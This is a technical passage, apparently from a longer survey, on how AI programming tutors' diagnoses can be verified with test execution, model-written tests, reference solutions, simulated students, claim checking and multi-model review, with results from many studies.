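A simpler design runs the program on the requirement's examples, adds the results to the prompt, and leaves the verdict to the model. Farrag tested this with the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix. The false-rejection rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points, to 14.4%, because 96 rejections of correct programs became acceptances but 57 acceptances became rejections. After Farrag settled the disputed labels, the improvement was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5's false-rejection rate rose by 2.4 points when it had the results.

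One likely reason is that the examples rarely test the disputed behavior. If a model rejects `largest` because it supposedly mishandles negative numbers, a correct result of 9 for [3, 9, 4] does not address that objection. In the filter experiment, programs and fixes often differed on inputs that the examples did not cover, such as very large integers, negative numbers and lists with repeated values. Many of the rejections were also right, so the model had no reason to withdraw them when a program passed a few easy examples.

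Some of the changes were probably due to chance. When Farrag asked again with no new evidence, 28 of 167 rejections became acceptances. Models may also give test results too little weight. Farrag cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two models that a program had passed all its tests did not significantly change their judgments.

Results that settle the disputed point can help much more. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six models review 122 patches (proposed code changes) that GPT-5.4 had written for real software. When given organized but unchecked notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 62% of the good patches and caught 69% of the faulty ones. When given the official test results, it judged every patch correctly. Five of the six models rejected fewer good patches and caught more faulty ones with the test results than with the notes.

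This experiment shows the most that test results could achieve, because the official tests also decided which patches counted as correct. A model only had to repeat their result, yet Qwen2.5 72B rejected 47% of the correct patches. On another set of patches, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the models, sometimes wrote that the tests had failed when the evidence showed that they had passed. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that software act directly on a clear test result. A tutor built this way would block any claim of a fault in a program that passes the tests, whatever the model concluded.

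### Letting the model run the code

Coding agents can run programs, so a tutor could leave the checking to the model. In a small exploratory test, Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to run Python while it reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). The six models without tools had rejected 8.8% of the correct programs on average. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, had rejected 16.8%.

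The agent's logs help explain why running code did not prevent these rejections. The agent used commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fixed version and ran only that. It ran the program as given in one review, and in the other two every attempt to run something failed. Running the fixed version can show that the fix works but not that the original was broken. For example, an agent that rewrote `largest` and got 9 for [3, 9, 4] might report a successful repair, although the student's version also returns 9.

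The test changed both the model and its access to tools, so it can't show whether running code made the agent better or worse. But it does show that an agent allowed to run the student's program may never do so. The tutor software can avoid this by always running the program before the model replies.

### Tests written by a model

If an exercise has weak tests or none, a model can write new ones. But in the Python course that Heickal and Lan studied, only about 66% of the tests GPT-4o mini wrote were valid.

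The software could have caught all the invalid tests by running each one on the student's program and the reference solution before showing it to the student. Coverage would have fallen to 66%, but every test shown would have exposed a difference between the two programs.

Still, a valid test may not be enough to help a beginner. Students who received generated tests were not significantly more likely to solve an exercise than students with no AI feedback, whereas those who received hints had more than twice the odds. Valid tests went with higher pass rates than invalid ones, but not with fewer further attempts. Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners often don't know how to use a counterexample. (They caution that these are associations, since students received feedback only after a failed submission.)

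Writing a good test involves choosing an input that exposes the bug and working out the right output. A model can choose the input more easily if it has the student's code. *Using Large Language Models for Student-Code Guided Test Case Generation* (2024) gives the example of an exercise on adding up a list while ignoring everything from a 6 to the next 7. The student's program looked for the 7 only immediately after the 6. A list with other numbers in between exposes this bug, and a model that has the code can deliberately choose such a list. But in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) report a trade-off between producing inputs that reveal a fault and predicting the right outputs, and models have difficulty doing both.

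When models write tests, their mistakes are usually in the expected outputs. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had older models write ten tests for each HumanEval exercise. About 98% of GPT-4o's inputs were valid, and about 90% of its expected outputs were right. But it got all the outputs right for only 59% of the exercises. For the other 41%, a correct program would fail at least one test.

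GPT-4o then used its own tests to repair its own programs. After one round of repair using details of the failed tests, the share of correct programs fell from 92.1% to 89.0%. When it used the benchmark's real tests instead, the share rose to 93.9%. The exercises were easy and most programs were already correct, so a program that failed a generated test was more likely to be correct than faulty. The same can happen with an exercise that most students have solved, although newer models probably predict outputs better.

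It is safest to have the model choose the inputs and the reference solution compute the outputs. But this still fails if an input breaks the rules of the exercise. *Automating Autograding* (2024) describes a test that passes two equal numbers to a function although the exercise rules this out. Three correct solutions then give three different outputs, so whichever one is the reference solution, the other two fail. The empty list would cause the same problem for `largest`, because a reference solution might return 0 for it while the student's equally correct program crashes.

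Chen and colleagues checked for invalid inputs by adding the exercise's conditions to the start of the reference solution. For `largest`, one line is enough:

```
    assert len(xs) > 0
```

If the model proposes an empty list, this line stops the reference solution with an error, and the software discards the test.

Without a reference solution, model-written tests are much weaker evidence. Guo and colleagues also tried to review patches without the official tests. They kept a generated test only if the software failed it before the patch, which showed that the test checked for something still missing. Patches that failed such a test were faulty 82% of the time, and patches that passed were correct only 30% of the time. But 74% of all the patches were faulty and 26% were correct, so neither result was much more informative than a guess based on those shares.

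### Comparing the student's program with a reference solution

A reference solution can also help the tutor find the fault. *DebugTA* describes a tutor that first compiles the student's program. If the compiler reports an error, a model uses the error message to suggest a correction. If the program compiles, the tutor takes these steps:

1. It searches other students' correct programs for the one whose text is most similar to the student's program.
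2. If the variable names differ a lot, a model renames the variables in the correct program to match the student's. The tutor can check that the renamed program still passes the tests and try again if it doesn't.
3. A model compares the two programs, with the requirement, and suggests a change.

Suppose a student submits the `largest` function that stops too early, and the most similar correct program calls its list `nums` and its running maximum `m`. After the tutor renames them `xs` and `best`, the only difference left might be `len(xs)` instead of `len(xs) - 1`, which leaves the model far less to work out.

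The researchers tested the tutor on faulty programs from three collections of exercises. GPT-4o mini played the student and applied the suggestions for up to three rounds. The table gives the share of programs that passed every test at the end, with GPT-4o mini also acting as the tutor. The figures in brackets are the shares that the researchers counted as failures because the simulated student had ended up copying the reference solution:

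| Method | CodeApex (easy) | ACMOJ (hard) | Code4Bench (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one prompt | 68.5% (19.4% copied) | 14.0% (11.0% copied) | 11.5% (14.9% copied) |
| DebugTA | 94.4% (5.6% copied) | 42.0% (5.0% copied) | 26.4% (9.2% copied) |

Counting copies as failures may understate how well the one-prompt tutor debugs. Even if every copied program had passed, the tutor would have reached about 88%, 25% and 26%, and DebugTA would still have been well ahead on two of the collections.

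Renaming the variables contributed the most. On ACMOJ, the programs passed 50.7% of their tests on average with the full procedure. This fell to 33.2% without the renaming, about the same as for debugging methods that used no reference solution, but only to 48.0% without the search for a similar program.

A simulated student may not behave like a real one, and the researchers compared it with only two people. On eight exercises, the simulated student's programs passed 46% of their tests, a beginner's 44% and a doctoral student's 71%. The beginner relied entirely on the suggestions, so they would probably have put a wrong one straight into the program.

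All the programs in the experiment were faulty, so the results don't measure invented errors. DebugTA's design could even encourage them, because it treats any program that compiles as having a logical error. If a student asked for help with a correct program, the model would compare it with another correct program and might present a harmless difference as the bug. Running the student's program on tests first would prevent most of these mistakes.

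### Weak tests and unfinished programs

A harmful fix can pass weak tests. Suppose the tests for `largest` are [3, 9, 4] and [3, 4, 9], and the student's loop stops too early. The tutor proposes starting with the last number, `best = xs[-1]`. The program now passes both tests, but it never checks the first number, because the loop still starts at the second. On [9, 3, 4], it returns 4, while the student's original program correctly returned 9.

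Published tests can be just as weak. Farrag found that 35 of the 40 faulty QuixBugs programs passed the tests released with them. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 504 patches passed tests that reproduced a reported bug, but a model judged 219 of them (43.5%) invalid, most often for not addressing the root cause. The model was sometimes wrong, for instance when it reported compilation errors in patches that had already passed their tests.

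Tests can also fail a program that is correct so far but unfinished. If a student has written only the first two lines of `largest`, the program fails every test, but both lines may be right. A tutor that treats every failed test as a mistake will then criticize work that the student hasn't finished.

The tutor in *ACE-TA* (2026) avoids this by dividing an exercise into steps. It checks the syntax of the code for the current step, adding a placeholder where a block is still empty, and runs the code in a sandbox. If the code runs, a model compares it with a reference solution for that step and accepts other ways of writing the same logic. The sandbox can catch a crash, but only the model checks whether the step is right, so the tutor can still invent an error.

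### Several faults at once

Beginners' programs usually contain more than one error, according to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, but test collections often leave such programs out. The researchers' new collection, for example, includes only faulty programs that differ from a correct one by a single line.

A strict verifier can block good advice when a student's program has several faults. Suppose a student's version of `largest` starts with `best = 0` and also never reaches the last number. The tutor correctly proposes extending the loop. The program now returns 9 for [3, 4, 9] but still returns 0 for [-3, -1]. A verifier that requires the fixed program to pass every test would withhold this fix. A better verifier would accept a fix that makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none that already passed.

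Even that rule can reject a good fix, because one fault can hide another. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) found that some Linux kernel patches fixed the original crash, but the same test then ran into a different bug that was already there. Similarly, correcting a line that crashes in a student's program may just let it run until it crashes on a later line, so every test still fails even though the advice was right. The verifier can recognize some of these cases by checking whether the program now gets further or gives a different error.

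### Claims that no test settles

A test can show that a program is wrong without showing why. When the models in Jin and Chen's study correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations matched the recorded symptom in more than 90% of cases, but the recorded type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on model and benchmark. Some of these mismatches may be disagreements about how to classify the bug, since the newer models in Farrag's study nearly always identified the faulty code. But a tutor can propose a fix that passes every test and still give a false reason for it, as GPT-4 Turbo did with some of the Munich programs.

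A verifier can check some statements about a programming language by running a small example. If a tutor says that `range(1, 3)` includes 3, running `list(range(1, 3))` gives [1, 2] and disproves it. But running code can't show whether a student wrote `len(xs) - 1` because of a false belief about `range`, a misreading of the exercise or a typing mistake, since the corrected program is the same in all three cases.

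## Verifiers that use a second model

Running the code can show that a program fails without showing why. A second model can check the tutor's explanation, but it may be wrong, sometimes in the same way as the tutor. How much it helps depends on what information it receives and how the software uses its answer.

### A simulated student

A good explanation of a bug should make the program easier to fix. Phung and colleagues turned this idea into a check in 2023, building on their earlier tool for syntax errors. GPT-4 is the tutor, and the weaker GPT-3.5 plays the student:

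1. The software runs the student's program on the course's tests and picks the first test it fails.
2. GPT-4 writes ten repaired programs. The software keeps those that pass every test and chooses the one closest to the student's program.
3. GPT-4 receives the requirement, the student's program, the failed test and the repair (if there is one). It writes a detailed explanation of the bug and a one-sentence hint.
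4. GPT-3.5 tries to repair the student's program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. The software runs these repairs on the tests.

Let n₁ be the number of correct repairs without the explanation and n₂ the number with it. The student gets the hint only if

n₂ ≥ n₁, and either n₂ ≥ 5 or n₂ ≥ n₁ + 2.5.

So the explanation must not make the program harder to repair, and it must lead to at least five correct repairs out of ten, unless the number of correct repairs rises from 0 to 3, 0 to 4, or 1 to 4. If a hint fails the check, the software starts again from the first step. After three failed attempts, it shows no hint, and a human tutor could take over.

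One student's program was meant to check whether a word reads the same backwards, but it reversed the original list instead of a copy and so compared the list with itself. GPT-3.5 repaired it twice without GPT-4's explanation and six times with it, so the hint passed. Another student's program merged two words letter by letter but sometimes started with the wrong word. GPT-4's explanation wrongly attributed the error to how the program cut up the words. GPT-3.5 produced eight correct repairs without this explanation and none with it, so the software withheld the hint. GPT-4's next two attempts also failed the check.

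The researchers tested the method on 79 faulty Python programs from seven exercises. Two experienced tutors rated the hints. The table gives the precision, with the coverage in brackets where the software could withhold hints:

| Source of the hint | Basic algorithms | Text patterns | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 with a failed test and a repair | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
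| The same, checked by GPT-3.5 | 94.7% (76.0%) | 97.6% (87.5%) | 95.5% (73.3%) |
| The same, checked by GPT-4 | 84.8% (92.0%) | 93.5% (95.8%) | 93.1% (96.7%) |
| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

With GPT-3.5 as the student, precision was about 95% or higher on all three sets, and coverage stayed above 70%. But more than half of the improvement over GPT-4 alone came from the failed test and the repair, before GPT-3.5 checked anything.

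The check also left students with about 11 fewer good hints and 6 fewer bad ones across all 79 programs. The samples are small. For the basic algorithms, 18 of the 19 hints shown were good, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to 99%.

When GPT-4 also played the student, nearly every hint passed, and precision was about the same as with no check. GPT-4 often repaired the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong. Suppose a student's `largest` function stops before the last number, but the tutor says the error is in the `>` sign. A weak model may follow this advice and fail to repair the program, while a strong one may also fix the real fault. If the strong model does so every time, n₁ and n₂ are both 10, and the wrong explanation passes.

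This makes the method hard to use with today's models. In *The Code Council* (Muepu, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and three other models each repaired all 100 faulty programs from course-style exercises at the first attempt. With such a model as the student, n₁ would be 10 for almost every program, so no explanation could raise the number of correct repairs. The prompt also tells the simulated student to reply "Explanation is bad" if it finds a mistake, and a current model might do this well. But the check would then depend on the model's assessment of the explanation, not on whether the explanation helps.

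Asking a strong model to act like a beginner may not solve this. According to *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a model in this role fills the gaps in the student's knowledge with its own. The paper proposes having the model predict what a particular learner will do next, so that it can use its knowledge instead of hiding it. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the problem the "competence paradox" and recommends specifying exactly what the simulated student knows, but does not test this in an experiment. *StudentSim* (2026) cites work by Scarlatos and colleagues in which simulated students differed from real ones in how many problems they solved and what errors they made.

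A small open model may be a better simulated student if it can repair some of the course's programs but not all, which an instructor could check on old submissions. Even then, the model may fail for different reasons than a beginner would, so an explanation that helps it may not help a real student. The real student also sees only the one-sentence hint, whereas the simulated student gets the full explanation. When Phung and colleagues used the hint for the check instead, precision on the basic algorithms fell to 89.3% and coverage to 56%.

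The method was designed for faulty programs, so the results don't show whether it would catch invented errors. It would probably miss those where the suggested fix is harmless. If the tutor tells a student with a correct `largest` function to start the loop at position 0, the changed program still works, so n₂ can be 10. Testing the student's program before the model replies is a simpler way to catch this.

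### Checking claims against course material

Another approach is to compare each statement in a reply with the course material. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that classifies the student's question and searches material approved by the instructor. It then selects a type of help, such as a hint or an explanation, and uses Llama 3.1 8B to write the reply.

The software splits the reply into single claims and finds the three most relevant course passages for each one. A smaller language model, DeBERTa, estimates the probability that each passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim follows from the passage. A claim counts as supported if the highest of these probabilities is at least 65%. The software then calculates the share of unsupported claims:

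U = unsupported claims / all claims

If U is above 0.20, or if the reply gives away more of the solution than the course allows, Llama writes a second draft using the verifier's feedback. If the second draft also fails, the tutor declines to answer directly and offers some guidance.

A reply with five claims can therefore pass when one is unsupported, even if that one is the diagnosis. Suppose the tutor tells the student with the correct `largest` function that Python counts from 0, that `xs[0]` is the first element, that `range` stops before its end point, and that a `for` loop repeats its body. The tutor then says that the student's loop misses the last number. The course material supports the first four claims, so the reply passes even though the error is invented.

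The researchers tested the tutor on 600 questions that instructors and teaching assistants had written, including 120 debugging cases:

| Tutor | Hallucination | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with a tutoring prompt | 16.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o mini with a tutoring prompt | 14.9% | 84.2% |
| EduGuard without a verifier | 10.0% | 86.8% |
| EduGuard with Llama checking its own reply | 7.7% | 87.4% |
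| EduGuard with DeBERTa | 4.9% | 90.1% |

When Llama checked its own replies, it reduced hallucination less than half as much as DeBERTa did. This suggests that a separate model helps, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap (5.6% to 10.1% for Llama and 3.4% to 6.7% for DeBERTa). The full tutor's hallucination rate was higher, at 6.8%, on 150 questions from public forums about a programming course.

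The hallucination measure favors EduGuard because the researchers define it as the share of claims that the course material does not support, and the verifier filters out those same claims. A true claim can count as a hallucination if the material does not mention it, and a false claim can go uncounted if a passage seems to support it. The share of correct replies is a better guide to whether students get good advice. On that measure, DeBERTa's improvement over no verifier was smaller, at 3.3 percentage points.

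The published percentages also don't quite fit the formulas. The shares of supported and unsupported claims should total 100%, but they total 94.3% for EduGuard and 73.6% for GPT-4o mini. The percentages may exclude unsupported claims that the tutor did not present as facts.

DeBERTa compares the claim only with course passages, not with the student's code. The passages can support a general statement about Python, but they can't show what a particular student's program does. "Your loop misses the last number" is true of the loop that stops too early and false of the correct one, but DeBERTa would give the same answer for both. If no passage resembles the claim, even a correct diagnosis counts as unsupported. If the course notes warn that beginners' loops often miss the last number, an invented error may count as supported.

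Hossain and colleagues found such problems when they examined 110 of the tutor's errors. In 24%, judging the claim required running or tracing the code. Another 31% occurred because the search did not find detailed enough material. The researchers suggest adding code execution to the verifier.

### A reviewer that looks for faults

Muepu and colleagues built a "council" in which one model repairs the program and another tries to find fault with the repair. It has five roles:

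- The Architect proposes a repaired program.
- The Skeptic looks for mistakes in the repair and either accepts it or rejects it with a critique.
- The Secretary turns the critique into a request for a new repair.
- The Pedagogue compares the accepted repair with the student's program and plans what to teach.
- The Mentor writes the hint, which is the only part that the student sees.

The Architect and the Skeptic have up to five attempts to agree. If they don't, the student gets a cautious, general hint. In the basic version, the models have only the exercise and the faulty program, so the Skeptic alone decides whether a repair passes.

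The researchers used 200 faulty submissions from an online judge, a website that tests programs automatically. Half came from course-style exercises and half from harder, contest-style problems. They ran the repairs on the judge's tests afterwards to score them. The single models and the councils repaired all the course programs, so they differed only on the contest problems:

| Tutor | Contest programs repaired | Faulty programs accepted | Hints that give away the solution |
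|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 11.3% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 69.6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude 4.5 | 68.4% | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.4% | 9.1% | 24.0% |
| Council-GPT | 79.8% | 6.5% | 13.5% |
| Council-CodeFirst | 83.8% | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Council-Conservative | 84.8% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Council-HybridStrong | 87.5% | 4.9% | 7.5% |

The third column gives false-acceptance rates, not rates of invented errors, although *The Code Council* calls them "false positives". Its introduction uses the term for a tutor that accepts faulty code, and the researchers counted hints that praised a failing program or told the student that it needed no change. Since all 200 programs were faulty, the study can't show how often a council would reject a correct one. A role that exists to find faults could plausibly make such rejections more common.

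The study provides a rough measure of misdiagnosis. The researchers compared the places mentioned in each hint with the lines the student later changed to get the program accepted. For single models, 59% to 64% of the places matched, and for councils, 70% to 78%. The measure is rough because a student may have changed other lines too.

A council also had up to five attempts at a repair, compared with one for a single model, and used roughly 50% more tokens. In Council-GPT, GPT-4o played every role and still repaired more contest programs than GPT-4o alone. The largest improvement came in Council-CodeFirst and Council-HybridStrong, where DeepSeek both wrote and reviewed the repairs. DeepSeek alone repaired 61.4% of the contest programs, while these councils repaired 83.8% and 87.5%. So their success is not evidence that a reviewer from a different company works better.

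The 3.7-point difference between these two councils is probably chance, because they used the same models in the Architect, Skeptic and Secretary roles and differed only in a teaching role that starts after the repair is final. Other differences of this size between the councils may also be chance. In addition, most of the published success rates are not whole percentages, though they should be, because each tutor produced one repair for each of 100 contest programs.

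In another version, the Skeptic could see a reference solution. This helped the councils only slightly. Council-HybridStrong's overall repair rate rose from 93.8% to 94.6%, and its false-acceptance rate fell from 4.9% to 3.7%. But at first, the Skeptic's critiques revealed details of the reference solution, which then appeared in the hints. The share of Council-HybridStrong's hints that gave away the solution rose from 7.5% to 38%. It fell to 15% after the researchers tightened the prompts and had the Secretary remove such details.

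The researchers also tested the effect of a wrong reference solution by replacing the correct one with a plausible but incorrect program in 40 contest cases. Depending on the council, 55% to 68% of the hints did not steer the student toward the wrong solution, 18% to 32% did, and 12% to 14% were incoherent or too general. The hints in the first group were not necessarily useful, because a vague suggestion to reconsider special cases also counted.

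These figures are uncertain as well, since percentages such as 58% and 68% can't come from 40 cases. According to the paper's conclusion, the council resisted in 88% of cases, compared with 24% for single models. This contradicts the detailed results, which don't include single models. Still, the detailed results suggest that a wrong reference solution can mislead both the reviewer and the student, so instructors should test reference solutions before relying on them.

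### When two models make the same mistake

A second model helps only if it can recognize the tutor's mistakes. Suppose 80% of a tutor's diagnoses are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones. The result depends on how many of the wrong ones it also accepts:

| Wrong diagnoses accepted | Coverage | Precision | Gain in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78% | 92% | 12 points |
| 70% | 86% | 84% | 4 points |
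| 90% | 90% | 80% | None |

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this gain in precision "verifier gain" and measures it for 37 models. The models solved problems in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, and checked their own and each other's answers. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

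Strong reasoning models gained little from checking their own solutions, possibly because they had already done so while solving the problem. Qwen3 and DeepSeek used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where checking an answer requires the same fact as producing it. The study included no programming tasks.

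#### Checking its own work

In an older experiment, self-checking made answers worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 74.7%. GPT-3.5 replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. A tutor that reviews a correct diagnosis could also replace it with a wrong one.

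Earlier studies had reported improvements, but they used the known answers to decide when the model should stop, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. With this help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. A tutor can similarly use test results to decide which repairs to leave alone.

The same researchers also compared debate with majority voting. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right, while a majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2%. A fair test of a council would therefore give a single model as many attempts as the council gets.

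Newer models can sometimes improve their own answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on questions about cause and effect rose from 74.0% to 78.3% after a review of its answers, though the study did not establish that this difference was statistically reliable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task. So an instructor can't assume that self-checking will help with debugging just because it helps with another task.

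Models also seem able to correct more of their own errors than they usually do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which measured the self-correction blind spot, found that making a model follow an error with a word such as "But" or "However" prompted it to correct itself. This suggests the models often had the knowledge they needed but did not use it.

#### Asking a different model

A verifier that uses a different model from the tutor may not make the same mistakes, but models' mistakes overlap more than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and slightly greater for models from the same company. So replacing both the tutor and the verifier with more accurate models may reduce mistakes but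 make the remaining ones harder to catch.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

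*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this overlap for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591. With N answers and a correlation of r between their errors, the number of independent answers that would be equally useful is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r).

For 30 answers, this gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or the equivalent of about 1.65 independent answers. If diagnoses were this correlated, asking 30 models about a student's program would be less useful than asking two independent ones. The correlation for programming diagnoses may be quite different.

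*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 functions, tutorials and presentation scripts written in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models.

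Claude's combined score for finding planted errors without reporting anything else was 28.6% in a new session, not significantly different from 27.1% in the original one. The new session also left out the original request, so the comparison isn't exact. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, did no better than Claude did in a new session. On code alone, Claude in a new session had the highest score, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4, but Song did not test whether this difference was significant.

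These scores depend on an automatic matching method that Song did not check by hand, and they count reports of real but unplanted errors as false. The study still shows that a different model can introduce its own mistakes. Reviewer models from other companies sometimes wrongly reported that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because they lacked information about it.

Two models are especially likely to share a mistake if it comes from a common programming habit, such as checking for an empty list even when the exercise rules one out. Farrag cites a study by Tong and Zhang in which a model that graded code was too strict because it required unnecessary error handling. A third model with the same tendency would add little evidence. If the software checks the tutor's example against the exercise's input rules, it can reject the empty list without using another model.

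## Verifiers that check the student's work and choose the next turn

In many tutoring systems, the verifier checks the student's work or latest answer before the tutor replies, or it ranks several possible replies and picks one.

Checking the student's work can prevent an invented error by showing that the work is correct, but it doesn't check what the tutor writes afterwards. Ranking possible replies helps only if at least one of them is good, and the ranking may depend on something other than whether the replies are true.

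### Checking the solution before replying

Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, studied tutors for mathematics word problems. A language model usually judges the student's solution and writes its reply in a single step. The researchers split this into two:

1. A verifier examines the student's solution, s, and compares it with a reference solution, r, if there is one. It produces an assessment, v.
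2. A model writes the reply, y, using the conversation so far, H, background material such as the problem, k, and the assessment.

The probability of a particular assessment and reply is then

p(y, v | H, k) = p(v | s, r) × p(y | H, k, v).

The first factor doesn't contain the reply, so the verifier assesses the student's work before the tutor writes anything. The reply then depends on that assessment through the second factor, so a mistake in the assessment can carry over into the reply.

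The researchers first tested the verifiers on 1,002 solutions, about half of them correct. Without a reference solution, GPT-3.5 rejected about 23% of the correct solutions and accepted about 57% of the wrong ones. With one, both rates fell to about 3%. These rates are calculated from the published F1 scores, assuming exactly half of the solutions were correct. The correct solutions were rewordings of reference solutions, so they were probably easier to recognize than a student's own method. Finding the first wrong step was harder, and no model scored above 0.70 out of 1, even with a reference solution.

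Four teachers then rated replies in 40 conversations. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 with different kinds of assessment:

| Assessment given to the tutor | Reply addresses the cause of the mistake | Reply is factually correct | Reply gives a useful next step without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Broad category of error | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| Description of the error | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |
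| Step-by-step comparison with a reference solution | 57.5% | 60.0% | 27.5% |

A detailed assessment helped a lot, but a label such as "careless" did not make the replies more accurate. The percentages are less reliable, because the teachers often disagreed with one another and rated only 45% of the replies by human teachers as correct.

A wrong description of the student's error could make the tutor's reply worse. For Llama 3 70B, 71.4% of replies were correct when the description was right, but only 33.3% when it was wrong. For GPT-3.5, 62.5% were correct in both cases. These conversations were built around wrong solutions, so they provide little evidence about invented errors in correct work.

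In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) trained small models with and without a signal indicating whether the student's solution was correct. GPT-5 judged whether the models' replies were factually accurate. For one version of Qwen3-4B, the signal raised the share of accurate replies from 60.7% to 74.6% for correct solutions and from 24.0% to 35.9% for wrong ones.

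So about a quarter of the replies to correct solutions still contained a factual error, even though the model had received the right verdict. Not all of these were invented errors, since a tutor can also misquote a number from the problem. GPT-5's replies to correct solutions were accurate 95.0% of the time, but GPT-5 also judged their accuracy.

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, warn that tutors that work in several steps tend to carry mistakes from early steps into later ones. Their method scores each possible reply under several teaching strategies and weights the scores by how likely each strategy is to be suitable. This can improve replies, but a more cautious version that prepared for the worst case sometimes favored generic replies. The method deals with uncertainty about how to teach, not about whether the student is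 right.

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) recommends that a programming tutor get its first verdict by running the student's code.

### Tracking what the student understands

Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct, Not Assist*, describe TreeInstruct, a tutor that guides students through debugging by asking questions. One component, the Instructor, writes the questions. Another, the Verifier, has four tasks:

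- Before the conversation, it lists what the student has to understand or do to fix the program.
- After each answer, it judges whether the answer is right and explains why.
- If the answer is right, it decides which items on the list the student has now completed.
- When an item is complete, it compares any fixes the student proposes with the known fixes.

Each item on the list is a state variable, which starts as false and becomes true when the student completes it. For the `largest` function that stops too early, the list might be:

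1. Understand that `range` stops before its end point.
2. Recognize that the loop never reaches the last number.
3. Change `len(xs) - 1` to `len(xs)`.

The questions about a state variable form a tree. Suppose the student is working on the second item, and the tutor asks which positions the loop visits in [3, 4, 9]. If the student answers "1 and 2", which is wrong, the tutor asks another question at the same level, such as what `range(1, 2)` produces. If the student correctly answers "only 1" but doesn't see why that is a problem, the tutor goes one level deeper and might ask which number is at position 2. Once the student completes the item, the tutor asks the student to propose fixes and starts a new tree for the next incomplete item. If the student gets stuck, the tutor explains the missing point and asks again.

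Kargupta and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86.3% for the Verifier. This combines four tasks and two models:

| Task | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing what the student has to do | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Judging an answer | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| Updating the list | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| Comparing the student's fixes with the known ones | 72.2% | 81.4% |

The researchers measured this on about ten programs, a fifth of their 50 programs with three bugs. The scores for judging answers and updating the list also include credit for a good explanation, so they don't measure only the share of right verdicts.

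Conversations about programs with three bugs took about ten turns on average. If the Verifier had an independent 87% chance of judging each answer correctly, it would judge all ten correctly in about 25% of ten-turn conversations. When it rejects a correct answer, the tutor asks again, and the student may conclude that the answer was wrong. Five volunteers who tried the tutor had a better experience with the stronger Verifier, because the weaker one led to more repetitive questions.

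When the researchers removed the state variables, the share of bugs for which the simulated student found the right fix fell by 18 percentage points, from 43.0% to 25.5% for syntax bugs and from 72.0% to 53.0% for conceptual ones. The share of questions relevant to the bugs fell by 47 points, and the share that followed logically from the conversation fell by 51. Without the variables, the tutor drifted away from the real bugs and repeated questions that the student had already answered.

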